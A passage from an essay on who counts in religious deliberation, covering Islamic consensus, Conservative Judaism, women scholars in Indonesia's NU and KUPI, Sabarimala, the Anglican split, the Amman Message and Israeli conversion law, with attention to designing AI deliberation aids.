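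Most Sunni jurists counted only *mujtahids* towards consensus. These are scholars who know the language, scripture and legal sources well enough to derive rules for themselves. The encyclopedia article *Ijmāʿ* explains that, on this view, the scholars reach consensus on behalf of the whole community and need not consider what the laity think. The website SeekersGuidance gives Muslims the same answer today in *Does the Consensus (Ijma‘) Refer Only to the Agreement of the Mujtahids*. The usual argument is that a legal opinion without evidence is a guess, and that laypeople who cannot assess the evidence have a duty to follow someone who can, so their agreement or disagreement does not affect the consensus.

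A minority thought that lay agreement was necessary for a consensus. They pointed out that the Prophet made his promise to the community, without singling out its scholars. Al-Amidi agreed, arguing that protection from error promised to a whole group need not belong to any part of it. This is consistent with his criticism of al-Ghazali, because he thought lay agreement was necessary but not sufficient.

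Al-Ghazali proposed a compromise. Every Muslim knows about duties such as praying five times a day and fasting in Ramadan, so the consensus on these matters includes everyone. On technical points, he argued, laypeople have already agreed to accept whatever the scholars agree on, so the scholars' consensus includes them too. The compromise preserves the idea that the whole community agrees, but it assumes laypeople's consent and gives them no way to withhold it, even if they object to a ruling on divorce, for example.

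Most jurists held that the dissent of even one mujtahid prevents a consensus, so a deliberation aid that followed this rule would need a list of every living mujtahid. No such list exists, and some jurists have doubted whether anyone in recent centuries fully qualifies. A program that searched digitised books and reported a "consensus" would have found only agreement among writers whose books had survived and reached its database. Searching books would suit Shi'ite theory slightly better. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, Shi'ites require agreement among their qualified jurists throughout the ages, especially in the first three centuries, so most of the jurists whose agreement is needed would be dead and known only from texts.

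The label "consensus" also matters more here than in an ordinary summary. SeekersGuidance explains that scholars may classify rejecting a consensus as disbelief if the basis for that consensus is decisive in both meaning and transmission. If a program wrongly reported a consensus of that kind, a Muslim who questioned the ruling could be accused of leaving Islam.

### Conservative Judaism: Catholic Israel

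Conservative Judaism grew up in the United States between Orthodoxy and Reform. Its rabbis hold that Jewish law is binding and that it has always developed. Solomon Schechter, who later led the movement's seminary in New York, gave it an influential account of authority in the introduction to his *Studies in Judaism* (1896). He argued that Jews have always lived by the Bible as later generations interpreted it, never by the bare text, and that authority therefore lies with the living body that interprets it. He called this body "Catholic Israel", using "catholic" in its older sense of universal, and did not identify it with a priesthood or the rabbis. He held that general custom sets the norm of Jewish practice.

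The idea has ancient support in the Talmud, the compilation of rabbinic debate, where in several places a scholar who is unsure of a rule is told to go out and see what the people do. But this advice only makes sense if the people are mostly trying to keep the law. In twentieth-century America, many Jews worked, shopped and drove on the Sabbath. If their practice set the norm, most of the Sabbath laws no longer applied, even though no one had argued for dropping them.

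A defender of Schechter can answer that his Catholic Israel extends over many centuries, so one lax generation cannot outvote the rest. That protects the law, but makes it hard to see how a living community could ever change it. Robert Gordis, a Conservative rabbi and biblical scholar, offered a different solution in his 1940s essay *Authority in Jewish Law*. He limited Catholic Israel to Jews who accept the authority of Jewish law and for whom observance is a genuine issue. This includes a woman who drives on the Sabbath and is troubled by it, but not a man to whom the Sabbath means nothing. Gordis needed to include people who break some rules, because practice could never change the law if only the fully observant counted.

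The choice between these definitions can determine the result. In 1950 the movement's law committee accepted an opinion that allowed Jews to drive to Sabbath services if they lived too far from a synagogue to walk. The rabbis who wrote it made a legal argument and did not count how many Jews drove. If they had asked a deliberation aid what Catholic Israel did, a roster of all American Jews would have shown widespread driving for every purpose, and a roster of the strictly observant would have shown almost none. Only Gordis's group could plausibly have supported something like the committee's answer, that driving to worship is different from driving to the shops.

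Schechter's rule would also require a tool to collect evidence of what Jews do, such as whether they keep kosher kitchens, and not only what they say in a consultation. Gordis's rule would add a screening question about a person's attitude to the law. Synagogue membership could be an unreliable substitute for this information, because some people join for their children's sake and some observant people cannot afford the fees.

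### Should a designer simply adopt the tradition's own rule?

There is a good case for following a tradition's own rule about whose judgement counts. Its members have to live with the result, and they are more likely to accept a group chosen by a rule they already know. Following the rule also respects their freedom of association, which a software company would infringe if it imposed lay votes on Catholic doctrine or Muslim legal consensus.

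But the rule is disputed within all three traditions. A designer who adopts "the Catholic rule" must choose between the commission's version, which counts practising believers, and the handbook's, which counts the baptised at large. "The Sunni rule" might mean al-Amidi's or the majority's, and "the Conservative rule" might mean Schechter's or Gordis's. Choosing the majority's version may be reasonable, but a designer who does so takes a side in that dispute and should not describe the result as neutral.

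Al-Ghazali noticed a legal version of the boundary problem nine centuries ago, when he considered a Muslim accused of heresy for believing that God has a body. He concluded that the man's opponents can't refute or exclude him by citing the agreement of everyone else. Their agreement is the consensus of the whole community only if he is no longer part of it, so they must first show by some other means that his belief puts him outside Islam.

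Rules that count only the judgement of the observant can hide disagreement, even if no one intends them to. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 Catholics who answer a diocesan consultation reject a moral teaching. If a program first removes everyone who rejects the Church's moral teaching, it will report that all 400 remaining respondents accept it. The International Theological Commission writes that when most of the faithful reject a decision, their faith may be weak, but the authorities may also have consulted them too little. The bishop cannot consider either explanation if he doesn't know that most respondents rejected the teaching.

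The commission could reply that its conditions are for judging opinions after the bishops have heard them, and do not restrict who may speak. This reading is fair, since the commission also affirms that all the faithful have a right to make their views known to their pastors. But on this reading, a designer should not use the conditions to decide who may take part.

Some qualifications leave more questions open than others. A mujtahid must know Arabic and legal method, but this leaves him free to approve or reject a new kind of contract. Gordis's test excludes anyone who denies that Jewish law is binding, so it settles that question but leaves open whether a Jew may drive to synagogue on the Sabbath. A requirement to accept existing moral teaching settles every question on which a teaching exists. Before adopting a rule, a designer can check whether it settles a dispute in advance by asking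 whether a qualified person could hold each of the competing positions.

Defenders of the tradition's rule can also reply that members who dislike it can try to change it through procedures the tradition accepts. The Catholic case supports this reply. Francis widened the synod's vote without repealing any regulation, since his 2018 law already provided for the presence of non-bishops. On 29 September 2026 the General Secretariat of the Synod published a commission's proposals to amend the canons on Church government and the participation of the faithful. The proposals are now before Pope Leo XIV, according to Dulle's *The bold canon law changes from the synod* (2026). InfoVaticana's *El Vaticano prepara una gran Asamblea eclesial para 2028* (2026) reported that the Vatican also plans an assembly of the wider Church for October 2028. A designer who built a more democratic roster in the meantime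 would pre-empt a decision Catholics are still making.

No single authority can change the rule of consensus for all Muslims, but Muslims have proposed changes and made some locally. The poet and philosopher Muhammad Iqbal argued around 1930 that an elected Muslim assembly was the only form consensus could take in modern times, partly because it would let laypeople with practical insight contribute to legal debate. In Indonesia, NU's scholars agreed at a 1992 conference that their forums could reason collectively by the methods of the legal schools when the old books contained no answer. In Conservative Judaism, the law committee can adopt a new position by a vote of its rabbis, and lay representatives attend but do not vote.

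These procedures give a designer good reason not to rewrite a tradition's rule, but they are less reassuring to the people the rule excludes, because those who already have authority run nearly all of them. Francis chose the lay voters of 2023 himself, from names supplied by bishops, and a later pope could choose to have none. Gigacz (2026), in *Synodal reform redesigns the table, but forgets some chairs*, makes a similar complaint about the new canon-law proposals, which include lay people only as individuals chosen by someone else and never include the lay movements that do much of the Church's work.

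A sensible approach is to follow the tradition's rule on who votes and who rules, but to collect views more widely than the rule requires. Even officials need those wider views to use their own procedures well. The Talmud tells of an old decree that forbade Jews to use oil made by gentiles. In the third century a rabbinic court lifted it, on the principle that a decree fails if most of the community cannot live with it. To apply that principle, the rabbis had to find out whether most Jews were keeping the decree, and they learned that it had never been widely kept. If they had asked only the Jews who kept it, they would have had no grounds for lifting it.

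## Should women and reformers count when they hold no office?

Before lifting the ban on gentile oil, the rabbis only had to find out whether Jews were keeping it. But people also keep rules that harm them. A wife may obey a marriage law because her family would cut her off if she didn't, and anyone who judged support by behavior would count her as a supporter. Political theorists call people in her position an *internal minority*, meaning members of a group who are at risk from its own rules or leaders. The name is slightly misleading, since women are the standard example and often make up half the group or more.

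### The argument over internal minorities

In the 1990s, many liberal philosophers thought governments should give minority cultures special rights, such as control over their own family law. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka argued that people need a secure culture to make meaningful choices, though he would have withheld these rights from groups that denied their members basic liberties. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin replied in her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* that Kymlicka's condition misses most discrimination against women, because that discrimination happens at home. She also pointed out that the leaders who negotiate for a group are mostly older men.

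One of her examples was polygamy in France, where the government quietly let immigrant men bring in more than one wife during the 1980s. When journalists eventually interviewed the wives, the women said they had barely tolerated polygamy in their home countries and found it unbearable in crowded French flats. Nobody had asked them about the policy, which was supposed to respect their culture.

Okin's best-known claim is that women in a very patriarchal minority might be better off if their culture died out or, preferably, changed. Her milder, practical proposal was to have women fully represented in negotiations over group rights, especially young women, because older women often help to enforce the culture's rules.

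In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), the legal scholar Ayelet Shachar explained why these conflicts are so often about family law. A group uses family law both to decide who belongs, through birth and marriage, and to divide property, custody and duties between spouses. Leaders who want to preserve the group therefore have a reason to control whom women marry, and women bear most of the burden of the group's autonomy. Julia Martinez, for example, belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American people in New Mexico, and married a Navajo man. Under a 1939 rule, their children were not members, though the children of a man who married an outsider were. She sued, and in 1978 the US Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear her claim, largely out of respect for the Pueblo's self-government.

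Shachar wanted to spare women the choice between their culture and their rights. She proposed that the group and the state share power over each dispute, so that a religious court might decide whether a couple is divorced while a civil court divides their property. If one authority failed a member, she could turn to the other, and leaders would have to reform or lose influence. But the plan relies on women to switch courts, which is hardest for those who depend most on their families.

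The political theorist Monique Deveaux wanted the members themselves to settle these disputes. In *Gender and Justice in Multicultural Liberal States* (2006), she argued that conflicts over custom are often struggles within a group over power and practical interests, even when leaders describe them as a clash of values. The people who live under a custom should therefore bargain over it together, which resembles applying the all-subjected principle inside one group. They don't have to agree on first principles, but nobody may intimidate anyone else, all of them must have a real chance to influence the result, and they must be able to reopen it later.

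Her main case was the reform of customary marriage in South Africa. Under the old law, many wives in these marriages were legally minors. In the late 1990s the law commission consulted chiefs, women's organisations and legal reformers, and in 1998 parliament passed the Recognition of Customary Marriages Act. The Act made wives the legal equals of their husbands and required both spouses to consent and to be at least 18. It also let men keep marrying more than one wife if a court first approved a contract dividing the property. Many women's groups disliked polygyny but accepted this, because a ban would have left women in polygynous marriages with no legal protection.

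An outsider who wrote the law from liberal principles would probably have banned polygyny, so the case supports Deveaux's view that consultation can produce a different result. But the Act's property rules did not cover marriages that predated it, and the Constitutional Court had to extend them to older monogamous marriages in 2008 and older polygynous ones in 2017.

### Do outsiders impose liberal rules?

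Azizah al-Hibri, a Muslim legal scholar, accused Okin of applying Western standards to traditions she knew little about. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas argued that a liberal state should tolerate even illiberal groups, as long as their members are free to leave. Deveaux's procedure is open to a similar complaint, because a chief who believes that elders should speak for their families will reject her condition that everyone must have a chance to influence the result. South African women also bargained with the chiefs under a constitution that guaranteed equality, which strengthened their position.

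Defenders of internal minorities usually reply that members themselves are making the demands. Rural women in South Africa campaigned for the new marriage law, and the Indian philosopher Uma Narayan wrote that her feminism began at home, with her mother's unhappiness as a young wife. A leader cannot dismiss a member's demand as foreign interference merely because foreigners agree with it.

This is a good reply, but it also applies to women who defend the existing rules. Okin thought that many older women had been drawn into enforcing their own subordination, and sometimes she was surely right. But the anthropologist Saba Mahmood studied women in Cairo's mosque movement who had deliberately taken up a demanding form of piety and saw modesty and obedience to God as virtues to cultivate. A designer who discounted their views as the result of pressure would be overruling members of the tradition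 on the basis of an outsider's theory.

### Women in NU's legal forum

Nahdlatul Ulama (NU), whose students now use chatbots to prepare for its legal forums, has decided questions about women's lives for a century. Ismah (2023), in *Women issuing fatwas*, cites a count showing that 45 of the 438 problems the national forum discussed between 1926 and 1999 concerned women, including whether they might ride bicycles, work at night or become village heads. Women attended mainly as "observers and participants", and only after a long campaign. NU did not admit women at first. At its 1938 congress, NU let two women speak. Another 8,000 travelled there at their own expense, and most had to stay outside. In 1946 NU recognised a women's wing, Muslimat, as a body with its own management, and a young women's wing, Fatayat, followed in 1950.

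Formal recognition brought little say over rulings. When the forum at NU's 2010 congress in Makassar discussed female circumcision, Fatayat argued that it was not part of Islamic worship, that the saying of the Prophet used to justify it was unreliable, and that a doctor's evidence showed a risk of infection. Fatayat's representatives had five to ten minutes to make this case and were refused a room for their own meeting. The majority ruled that the practice was lawful, citing the Shafi'i school. Two women on NU's council of experts, Huzaemah Yanggo and Faizah Ali Sibromalisi, agreed with the majority, so including more women might not have changed the result.

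In a local dispute in Jepara, Central Java, women influenced a ruling they had no power to make. In 2007 Hindun Anisah, who sat on the board of NU's family welfare institute there, wanted a ruling against unregistered marriages. If a husband leaves such a marriage, his wife has little protection, and the children cannot get birth certificates. Since the women could not issue a ruling themselves, the institute invited male NU scholars to discuss the question. The scholars concluded that these marriages were forbidden because of the harm they cause.

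Most of Jepara's NU scholars rejected that conclusion because the institute was not an authorised forum, and they called one of their own. Before it met, Hindun and her colleagues gave their draft to the scholars who had already agreed with it. The women then had to listen in silence until the forum decided. All but one of the local branch representatives took the institute's side, but the final reviewer still ruled unregistered marriage permissible. Hindun objected that he had ignored the majority. After a postponement, the forum declared such marriages forbidden.

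Women used similar methods elsewhere, holding meetings alongside NU congresses and approaching sympathetic leaders. They also tried to remove the usual reason for excluding them, that they did not know the classical texts well enough. Rahima, an Islamic women's organisation founded in 2000, taught women to read advanced works that normally only male students studied, and trained them to examine how the texts treat women. Its programme had some 300 graduates by about 2017, according to *Chronicles of a Collective Claim to Religious Authority* (Chandrakirana and Kodir, 2025). Better training did not always gain women entry. At NU's 2015 congress, Umdatul Baroroh, who teaches at a boarding school, had to follow the forum from the terrace of a neighbouring house because all the participants were men.

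### A congress of women scholars

In April 2017 Rahima and two allied organisations held the first Congress of Indonesian Women Ulama (KUPI) at a woman-run boarding school near Cirebon. *Ulama* are Islamic scholars. Ismah counts 519 registered participants and 131 observers. Most had links to NU, but the congress also drew people from groups that hardliners call heretical, including Shia and Ahmadiyya Muslims, according to Magdalene's *Inaugural Indonesian Women Ulema Congress Targets Gender Injustice*.

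The participants issued three rulings. The first declared sexual violence forbidden both inside and outside marriage, and distinguished rape from adultery, which requires different proof and punishment. The second made it a duty to prevent child marriage, and the third forbade the destruction of nature in the name of development. At a second congress, in Jepara in 2022, KUPI issued five more rulings, including one that forbids female circumcision without a medical purpose, as The Jakarta Post's *The emerging pressure group women ulema* (2022) reported. That ruling contradicts NU's 2010 ruling. Neither is legally binding, so Indonesian Muslims can now choose between them.

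KUPI's method differs from NU's mostly in how it uses women's experience. NU's scholars usually describe a problem briefly and look for an answer in the classical books. KUPI's drafters start with a long description of the problem, including data and accounts from the people affected. Nur Rofiah, one of the movement's leading thinkers, argues that a just ruling must consider menstruation, pregnancy, childbirth, recovery from birth and breastfeeding, which men do not experience, as well as social harms such as violence and the double burden of paid work and housework. In 2017, to avoid controversy, the organisers listed only the Qur'an, the Prophet's sayings, scholars' opinions and the Indonesian constitution as formal sources, and used women's experience to interpret them. Faqihuddin Abdul Kodir, a founder of the movement, has since called that experience an authoritative source in its own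 right.

The organisers were equally careful about how they worded questions. Asking whether child marriage is lawful would have put them in direct conflict with earlier fatwas, so they asked about preventing child marriages that cause harm. They also called their rulings "outcomes of religious consultation", because some members of the Indonesian Ulama Council, the country's main body for issuing fatwas, said the word "fatwa" belonged to the council. A deliberation aid would face similar choices. If asked whether the books allow a practice, it would compare the opinions of authors who were nearly all men. To answer a question about harm, it would need evidence from wives and daughters.

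KUPI also selected who took part. Its organisers aimed for 70 to 80 per cent of participants to be women leaders with an Islamic background, knowing that this would leave less room for secular activists. For each ruling, a team of scholars and activists prepares a draft, all participants can discuss it in an open session, and a smaller KUPI team writes the final text.

The most contentious choice was the definition of a woman scholar. KUPI distinguishes between two Indonesian terms: *perempuan ulama*, who are female scholars whatever they think about gender, and *ulama perempuan*, who are scholars of either sex committed to gender equality. The congress is for the second group, so it includes men such as Husein Muhammad, a senior boarding-school leader who taught in Rahima's programme. It might exclude Huzaemah Yanggo, a female scholar who supported the 2010 ruling on circumcision and later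 questioned whether KUPI's participants were really experts.

This definition fails the test of whether a qualified person could hold each of the competing positions, at least when the disagreement is about gender equality. That is reasonable for a movement. Mubadalah.id's *KUPI Bukan Lembaga Formal*, on a website that Kodir started, describes KUPI as a shared movement open to anyone with its outlook rather than a formal institution. But a designer who took KUPI's rulings as the opinion of Indonesia's women scholars would leave out women who disagree, so a summary should present the rulings as the position of a faction that includes both men and women.

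The congresses also changed whom people ask. Hindun Anisah, who hosted the second one, told Chandrakirana and Kodir that people used to take questions about menstruation to her husband, who then asked her. A program that read the school's records from those years would have credited him with her knowledge. Since the congress, more people have written to her directly on Instagram. The wider effect is uncertain, because Chandrakirana and Kodir helped found KUPI and interviewed only the two hosts, who had more to gain from KUPI than most participants. Both hosts said that resistance was still strong at the centres of traditional authority. A third congress is due in 2027, according to Sunan Kalijaga State Islamic University's *KUPI (the Congress of Indonesian Women Ulama) Reaffirms Commitment* (2025).

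### Sabarimala: women on both sides

Women are even more visibly divided over Sabarimala, a hilltop temple in the Indian state of Kerala whose deity, Ayyappa, is celibate. Custom barred women aged 10 to 50. On 28 September 2018, India's Supreme Court ruled by four to one that the custom was unconstitutional, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Sabarimala Reference*. The only woman on the bench, Indu Malhotra, dissented. She argued that judges should not ordinarily decide which religious practices are rational, and that the people who brought the case did not claim to be devotees of Ayyappa.

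Many women devotees opposed the change. Some had already started a campaign called Ready to Wait, promising not to visit until they were past 50. Others wanted to go. In January 2019 Bindu Ammini and Kanakadurga, both in their forties or close to it, entered the temple under police protection, and the priests closed it for a purification ritual. The two women later joined the court case as intervenors, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Sabarimala Review*.

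The dispute is still open. In November 2019 the court left the challenges to its ruling undecided and sent seven wider questions about religious freedom to a larger bench. Nine judges heard arguments for 16 days and reserved judgment on 14 May 2026. On 25 November, Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court likely to pronounce verdict in Sabarimala reference case by December* reported that one of the judges had hinted that the verdict would come before the court's Christmas break begins on 18 December.

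If a designer reserved half the places in a consultation on Sabarimala for women, women from one side of the dispute could fill all of those places, so the designer would also have to check that women from both sides were present. The quota would still be useful because women on both sides live with the custom in a way that men do not. A woman who wants to wait until she is old enough to enter the temple, for example, can explain what the wait means to her better than a priest can.

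### Does a seat bring influence?

Even a balanced list of participants does not ensure that all of them affect the result. The political scientists Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker tested this experimentally in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012). They divided 470 people into 94 groups of five, with zero to five women in each. Each group discussed how to distribute income and had to choose a principle that would apply to money its members earned in a later task. The researchers randomly assigned groups to decide either by majority vote or unanimously. They recorded how long each person spoke, and afterwards asked the members to say who had been most influential.

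In most of the mixed groups, women spoke for less than three-quarters as long as men. The gap was largest where women were few and the majority decided, and the other members of those groups were also less likely to name a woman as the most influential. The gap disappeared under majority rule when women greatly outnumbered men, and under unanimous rule when women were few. This is probably because a majority can ignore a lone woman, but people who need her consent have to find out what she thinks. Unanimity protects any small minority, however, so it helped the men where women outnumbered them and is not a general remedy.

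At the Catholic assembly in Bangkok, 16 of the 80 Asian participants were women, so if the organisers had spread them evenly across groups of five, each group would have had one woman. The comparison with the experiments is imperfect, because the Bangkok groups wrote summaries, while the experimental groups voted on a choice between principles. The experiments also involved Americans discussing money with no bishops present, and a laywoman might find it harder to contradict a cardinal than a stranger. If she decided not to make a point, a program that summarised the groups' notes could not recover it.

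In some traditions, who can override a decision matters more than the rule for making it. The representatives in Jepara had nearly all agreed when the final reviewer ruled against them. Hindun won only because she could object and make the forum reconsider.

### Who counts as an internal critic?

Reformers without office include men as well as women, and their opponents often say they are arguing from outside the tradition. In *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987), the political theorist Michael Walzer argues that critics are usually more effective when they share a life with the people they criticise and appeal to those people's own commitments. His example is the biblical prophet Amos, who accused the Israelites of breaking laws they already accepted. Jonah, by contrast, went to the foreign city of Nineveh and could appeal only to the most basic morality.

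By that standard Fatayat's case against circumcision was mostly internal, since it depended on whether a saying of the Prophet was reliable. NU's leaders nevertheless suspected that Western donors were behind its members' activism. The Ford Foundation did pay for some of the training in boarding schools, and Indonesian activists did read foreign Muslim feminists in translation. But an idea's origin is a poor test of whether it belongs in a tradition. Al-Ghazali brought Greek logic into Islamic legal theory, and few Muslims would call him an outsider for that. Funding is a fair reason to ask whose priorities a campaign serves, but it doesn't show whether a saying of the Prophet is reliable.

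Official rank does not settle who counts either. In 2004 the Muslim scholar Musdah Mulia, then a senior adviser at Indonesia's Ministry of Religion, led the drafting of a new Islamic family law based on the view that equality between men and women is Islamic. Conservatives attacked the draft at once, some people threatened her with violence, and the ministry closed the project. Chandrakirana and Kodir write that KUPI's founders learned from this to claim religious authority together, so that no one would face such attacks alone.

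India's judges now have to consider a legal form of the same question. The last of the seven questions before them, listed in LiveLaw's *Sabarimala Reference* (2026), is whether someone who does not belong to a religious group may challenge its practices through a public-interest lawsuit. A good reason to say no is that people with no stake in a temple could otherwise keep its worshippers in court for years. But a rule that only devotees may sue requires someone to decide who is a devotee. The usual evidence of devotion to Ayyappa is the pilgrimage to Sabarimala, and the disputed custom prevents a woman of 30 from making it.

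If officials decide who counts as an internal critic, they can disqualify the people who criticise them, but if critics decide for themselves, anyone can claim the title. A drafting team that is only giving people a voice can avoid settling this by asking whether a person lives under the rule and whether their argument relies on sources that other members accept. Someone who meets either condition has something to contribute. The 30-year-old at Sabarimala may meet both, and she can show it without a priest vouching that she is a believer.

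## Do emigrants, converts, former members and breakaway branches belong?

Most people on either side of the Sabarimala dispute would accept that their opponents are Hindus. In other disputes, one side denies that the other belongs to the tradition. Both halves of a divided church may keep its name, and one rabbi may refuse to marry a convert whom another rabbi accepted.

### Which Anglicans hold the Anglican view?

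The Anglican Communion is a group of 42 self-governing churches, called provinces, with historical ties to the Church of England. The Archbishop of Canterbury invites bishops from the other provinces to meetings but does not govern those provinces. Communion with Canterbury is the usual mark of membership. In 2008, conservatives who believed that some provinces had abandoned the Bible's teaching, especially on homosexuality, founded the Global Anglican Future Conference (Gafcon).

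On 16 October 2025, in *The Future Has Arrived*, Gafcon's primates (the senior bishops of their provinces) rejected the Archbishop of Canterbury and the three international meetings that link the provinces, and told their own provinces to stop attending those meetings. They made assent to the Jerusalem Declaration, a 2008 statement of belief, the condition of membership. They denied that they had left the communion, writing "we are the Anglican Communion".

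According to Gafcon's *The Abuja Affirmation* (2026), 347 bishops and 121 other leaders from 27 provinces met in Nigeria in March 2026 to inaugurate the Global Anglican Communion. Goddard notes in *The Future of the Anglican Communion?* that they created a council. Many observers had expected them to elect a rival to the archbishop. Gafcon lets provinces, dioceses, parish councils and individuals join by assenting to the declaration. Its office-holders must not attend Canterbury's meetings, but other members may remain in the Church of England.

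The older body met in Belfast that summer. Representatives of 37 of the 42 provinces attended, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Christian Unity's *Catholic Church represented at Anglican Consultative Council meeting* (2026). They considered one proposal to replace the requirement of communion with Canterbury with a looser "historic connection", and another to share out the archbishop's central role. They rejected shared leadership by 72 votes to 8, called communion with Canterbury "vital" and asked for three more years of discussion, according to Church Times' *‘Communion with the See of Canterbury’ remains vital, ACC-19 agrees* (2026).

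By late 2026 the two sides had neither reconciled nor completely separated. Their general secretaries met in August and made little progress (The Tablet, *Gafcon keeps contact with Anglican Communion despite forming breakaway council*, 2026). Gafcon announced the same month that it would put its headquarters in Abuja (Crossmap News, *Gafcon-led Global Anglican Communion to establish headquarters in Abuja, Nigeria*, 2026). Its general secretary, Paul Donison, has since stepped down after his election as a bishop (Evangelicals Now, *Paul Donison elected as bishop in the Anglican Church in North America*, 2026). Drake (2026), in *RUN*, found no documented case of a provincial synod voting to leave the older Communion. Drake is a critic of Gafcon and used to direct the older Communion's communications, but readers can easily check his point against the official list, which still included Rwanda,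 Uganda and Nigeria although they boycott the meetings.

An AI tool's account of the Anglican view of same-sex marriage depends on whom it counts as Anglican. If it counts the provinces on Canterbury's list, it will find disagreement. In the Lambeth Conference's *Lambeth Call Human Dignity* (2023), the bishops wrote that many provinces do not permit same-sex marriage, that others have blessed it, and that they would go on "walking together". If it counts everyone who assents to the Jerusalem Declaration, it will find no disagreement, because they have all affirmed that marriage is between one man and one woman.

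Gafcon's membership test therefore settles the question in advance, so Canterbury's list, which leaves it open, is better for finding out what Anglicans think. But Gafcon's leaders object to the idea that Anglicans may disagree about this and remain one church, so presenting both views as Anglican in a summary also means taking a side.

Counting people doesn't produce a neutral answer either. Church Times (2022) printed a speech in which Justin Welby, then archbishop, said that the vast majority of Anglicans opposed changing the teaching on marriage. In 2023 the primates aligned with Gafcon claimed to represent about 85 per cent of Anglicans. Jeffries, in *What Portion of the Anglican Communion Does Gafcon and the GSFA Represent?*, defends that figure but concedes that by official membership the two sides have about half each. He gets 85 per cent by estimating Sunday attendance. The Church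 of England reports 26 million members, but fewer than 900,000 attended on a typical Sunday before the pandemic. The Nigerian and Ugandan churches don't record attendance, so Jeffries relies on bishops' word that nearly all their members attend.

Other researchers doubt the African figures. The Church of Nigeria usually claims some 18 to 20 million members. The sociologist Andrew McKinnon used national surveys to estimate that about 7.6 million Nigerians called themselves Anglicans in 2016, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Evidence for rapid growth of 'orthodox' Anglican churches in sub Saharan Africa*. Christian Today's *Anglican membership figures could be out by millions* reports that the researcher Daniel Muñoz estimated fewer than 2 million active Anglicans in Nigeria and about 1.7 million in England. A roster weighted by official membership would give England more influence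 than Nigeria. Jeffries's method would give Nigeria about twenty times as much influence as England, and Muñoz's estimates would give the two nearly equal influence.

Jeffries also assumes that worshippers agree with their primates, and that two conservative groups form one side. By his own count, only 70 per cent of active Anglicans are clearly aligned with Gafcon. Much of the remainder comes from the Global South Fellowship of Anglican Churches (GSFA), whose leaders share Gafcon's view of marriage but have stayed in the older Communion. Nine of its provinces took part in Belfast, according to GSFA's *Statement of the Global South Fellowship of Anglican Churches* (2026), but some delegates would not take communion with the others. They also complained that the council elected no African nominee to its standing committee, although most Anglicans live in Africa. A designer who sorted Anglicans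 into Canterbury's side and Gafcon's could not place these provinces in either.

### Eight schools in Amman

Muslim leaders have tried the opposite approach, a list meant to stop people from excluding one another. Militants in Iraq and elsewhere were justifying the murder of other Muslims by declaring them unbelievers, a practice called *takfir*. In November 2004 King Abdullah II of Jordan issued The Amman Message, a statement about what Islam is. He then asked 24 senior scholars who is a Muslim, who may issue fatwas, and whether anyone may declare a Muslim an apostate. In July 2005 about 200 scholars from 50 countries met in Amman and agreed on the answers.

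The Amman Message recognised eight schools of Islamic law: the four main Sunni schools, the Ja'fari and Zaydi schools of Shi'ite Islam, the Ibadi school, which is strongest in Oman, and the small Zahiri school. It forbade declaring their followers apostates. It extended this protection to followers of "real" Sufism and "true" Salafi thought, and to any group that accepts the basic beliefs and duties of Islam and denies no self-evident tenet. This agreement between senior Sunni and Shi'ite scholars was a considerable achievement in a region where people were being killed because of such declarations, known as takfir.

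The most obvious omission from the Amman list is the Ahmadis, who regard Mirza Ghulam Ahmad, who died in India in 1908, as a prophet subordinate to Muhammad. Ahmadis could argue that they qualify because their community largely follows Hanafi law. But most other Muslims think it self-evident that Muhammad was the last prophet, so they can use the final clause to exclude them. The list therefore gives Ahmadis no clear protection, although few Muslims need it more. In 1974 Pakistan's parliament amended the constitution to classify them as non-Muslims, and under a 1984 law they can go to prison for calling themselves Muslims.

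The Ismailis, a Shi'ite community led by the Aga Khan, have no school on the list either, but their leaders took part. The Institute of Ismaili Studies' *The International Islamic Conference Amman Jordan* records that the Aga Khan sent a message of support linking his community to the Ja'fari school. Two of the institute's staff also signed. A community with well-connected leaders could therefore be included under a listed school, but a program that matched people to the eight names would not detect this.

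The organisers called the result a consensus of all Muslims that is binding in religious law. But the signatories named in *The Amman Message*, a booklet from the Jordanian research centre RISSC, include several presidents, a singer and a book distributor, none of whom would count towards a consensus under the usual Sunni rule. A consensus that included laypeople would have needed far more of them, and they would not have been the organisers' guests. *Official Islam and the Limits of Communicative Action* (Browers, 2011) likewise contrasts the message's appearance as an open exchange of reasons with how its sponsors produced and used it.

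A list that protects people from violence isn't necessarily a good guide to who belongs to the community. The signatories also ruled that nobody may issue a fatwa outside the methods of the existing schools or found a new school, which would exclude Muhammad Iqbal's elected assembly. The booklet's publishers wanted governments to use the message in legislation to define Islam. If a government did so, people who simply weren't mentioned in 2005 could legally be excluded from the religion.

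### Converts whom some rabbis reject

Israel's Law of Return gives Jews a right to citizenship. Since 1970 it has defined a Jew as someone who has a Jewish mother or has converted, and who does not belong to another religion. Parliament did not specify which conversions count. The Supreme Court first accepted Reform and Conservative conversions from abroad, and then ruled by eight to one on 1 March 2021 that those carried out in Israel count too. The 2021 case had lasted more than 15 years, partly because the judges kept giving parliament time to legislate.

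Esther Hayut, the court's president, emphasised that the judges were interpreting a civil law, not deciding a religious question. The ruling did not affect the Chief Rabbinate, the Orthodox body that controls Jewish marriage in Israel. A Reform convert can therefore become a citizen as a Jew and still be unable to marry a Jew there. The two definitions of who is Jewish serve different purposes, and the judges could protect a convert's right to citizenship without telling Orthodox rabbis whose marriages to perform.

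An Orthodox conversion does not always settle whether a convert is Jewish. A Danish-born woman who had converted in an Orthodox court had lived in Israel as a Jew for about 15 years when she went to a rabbinical court in Ashdod for a divorce. The judge asked how strictly she kept the commandments, then declared her conversion void, which put her children's Jewish status in doubt. In 2008 the High Rabbinical Court upheld his decision and questioned thousands of other conversions under the same senior rabbi, Haim Druckman. The Supreme Court overturned that judgment in 2012.

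A born Jew who drives on the Sabbath breaks the law but remains a Jew, whereas a convert who does the same may give a hostile judge evidence that she never sincerely converted. If a deliberation aid asked about Sabbath observance, converts would have a reason to stay silent or lie, and a drafting team that kept their names with their answers could put their marriages at risk. Converts therefore need confidentiality as well as a place on the roster.

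### A monastery in Australia

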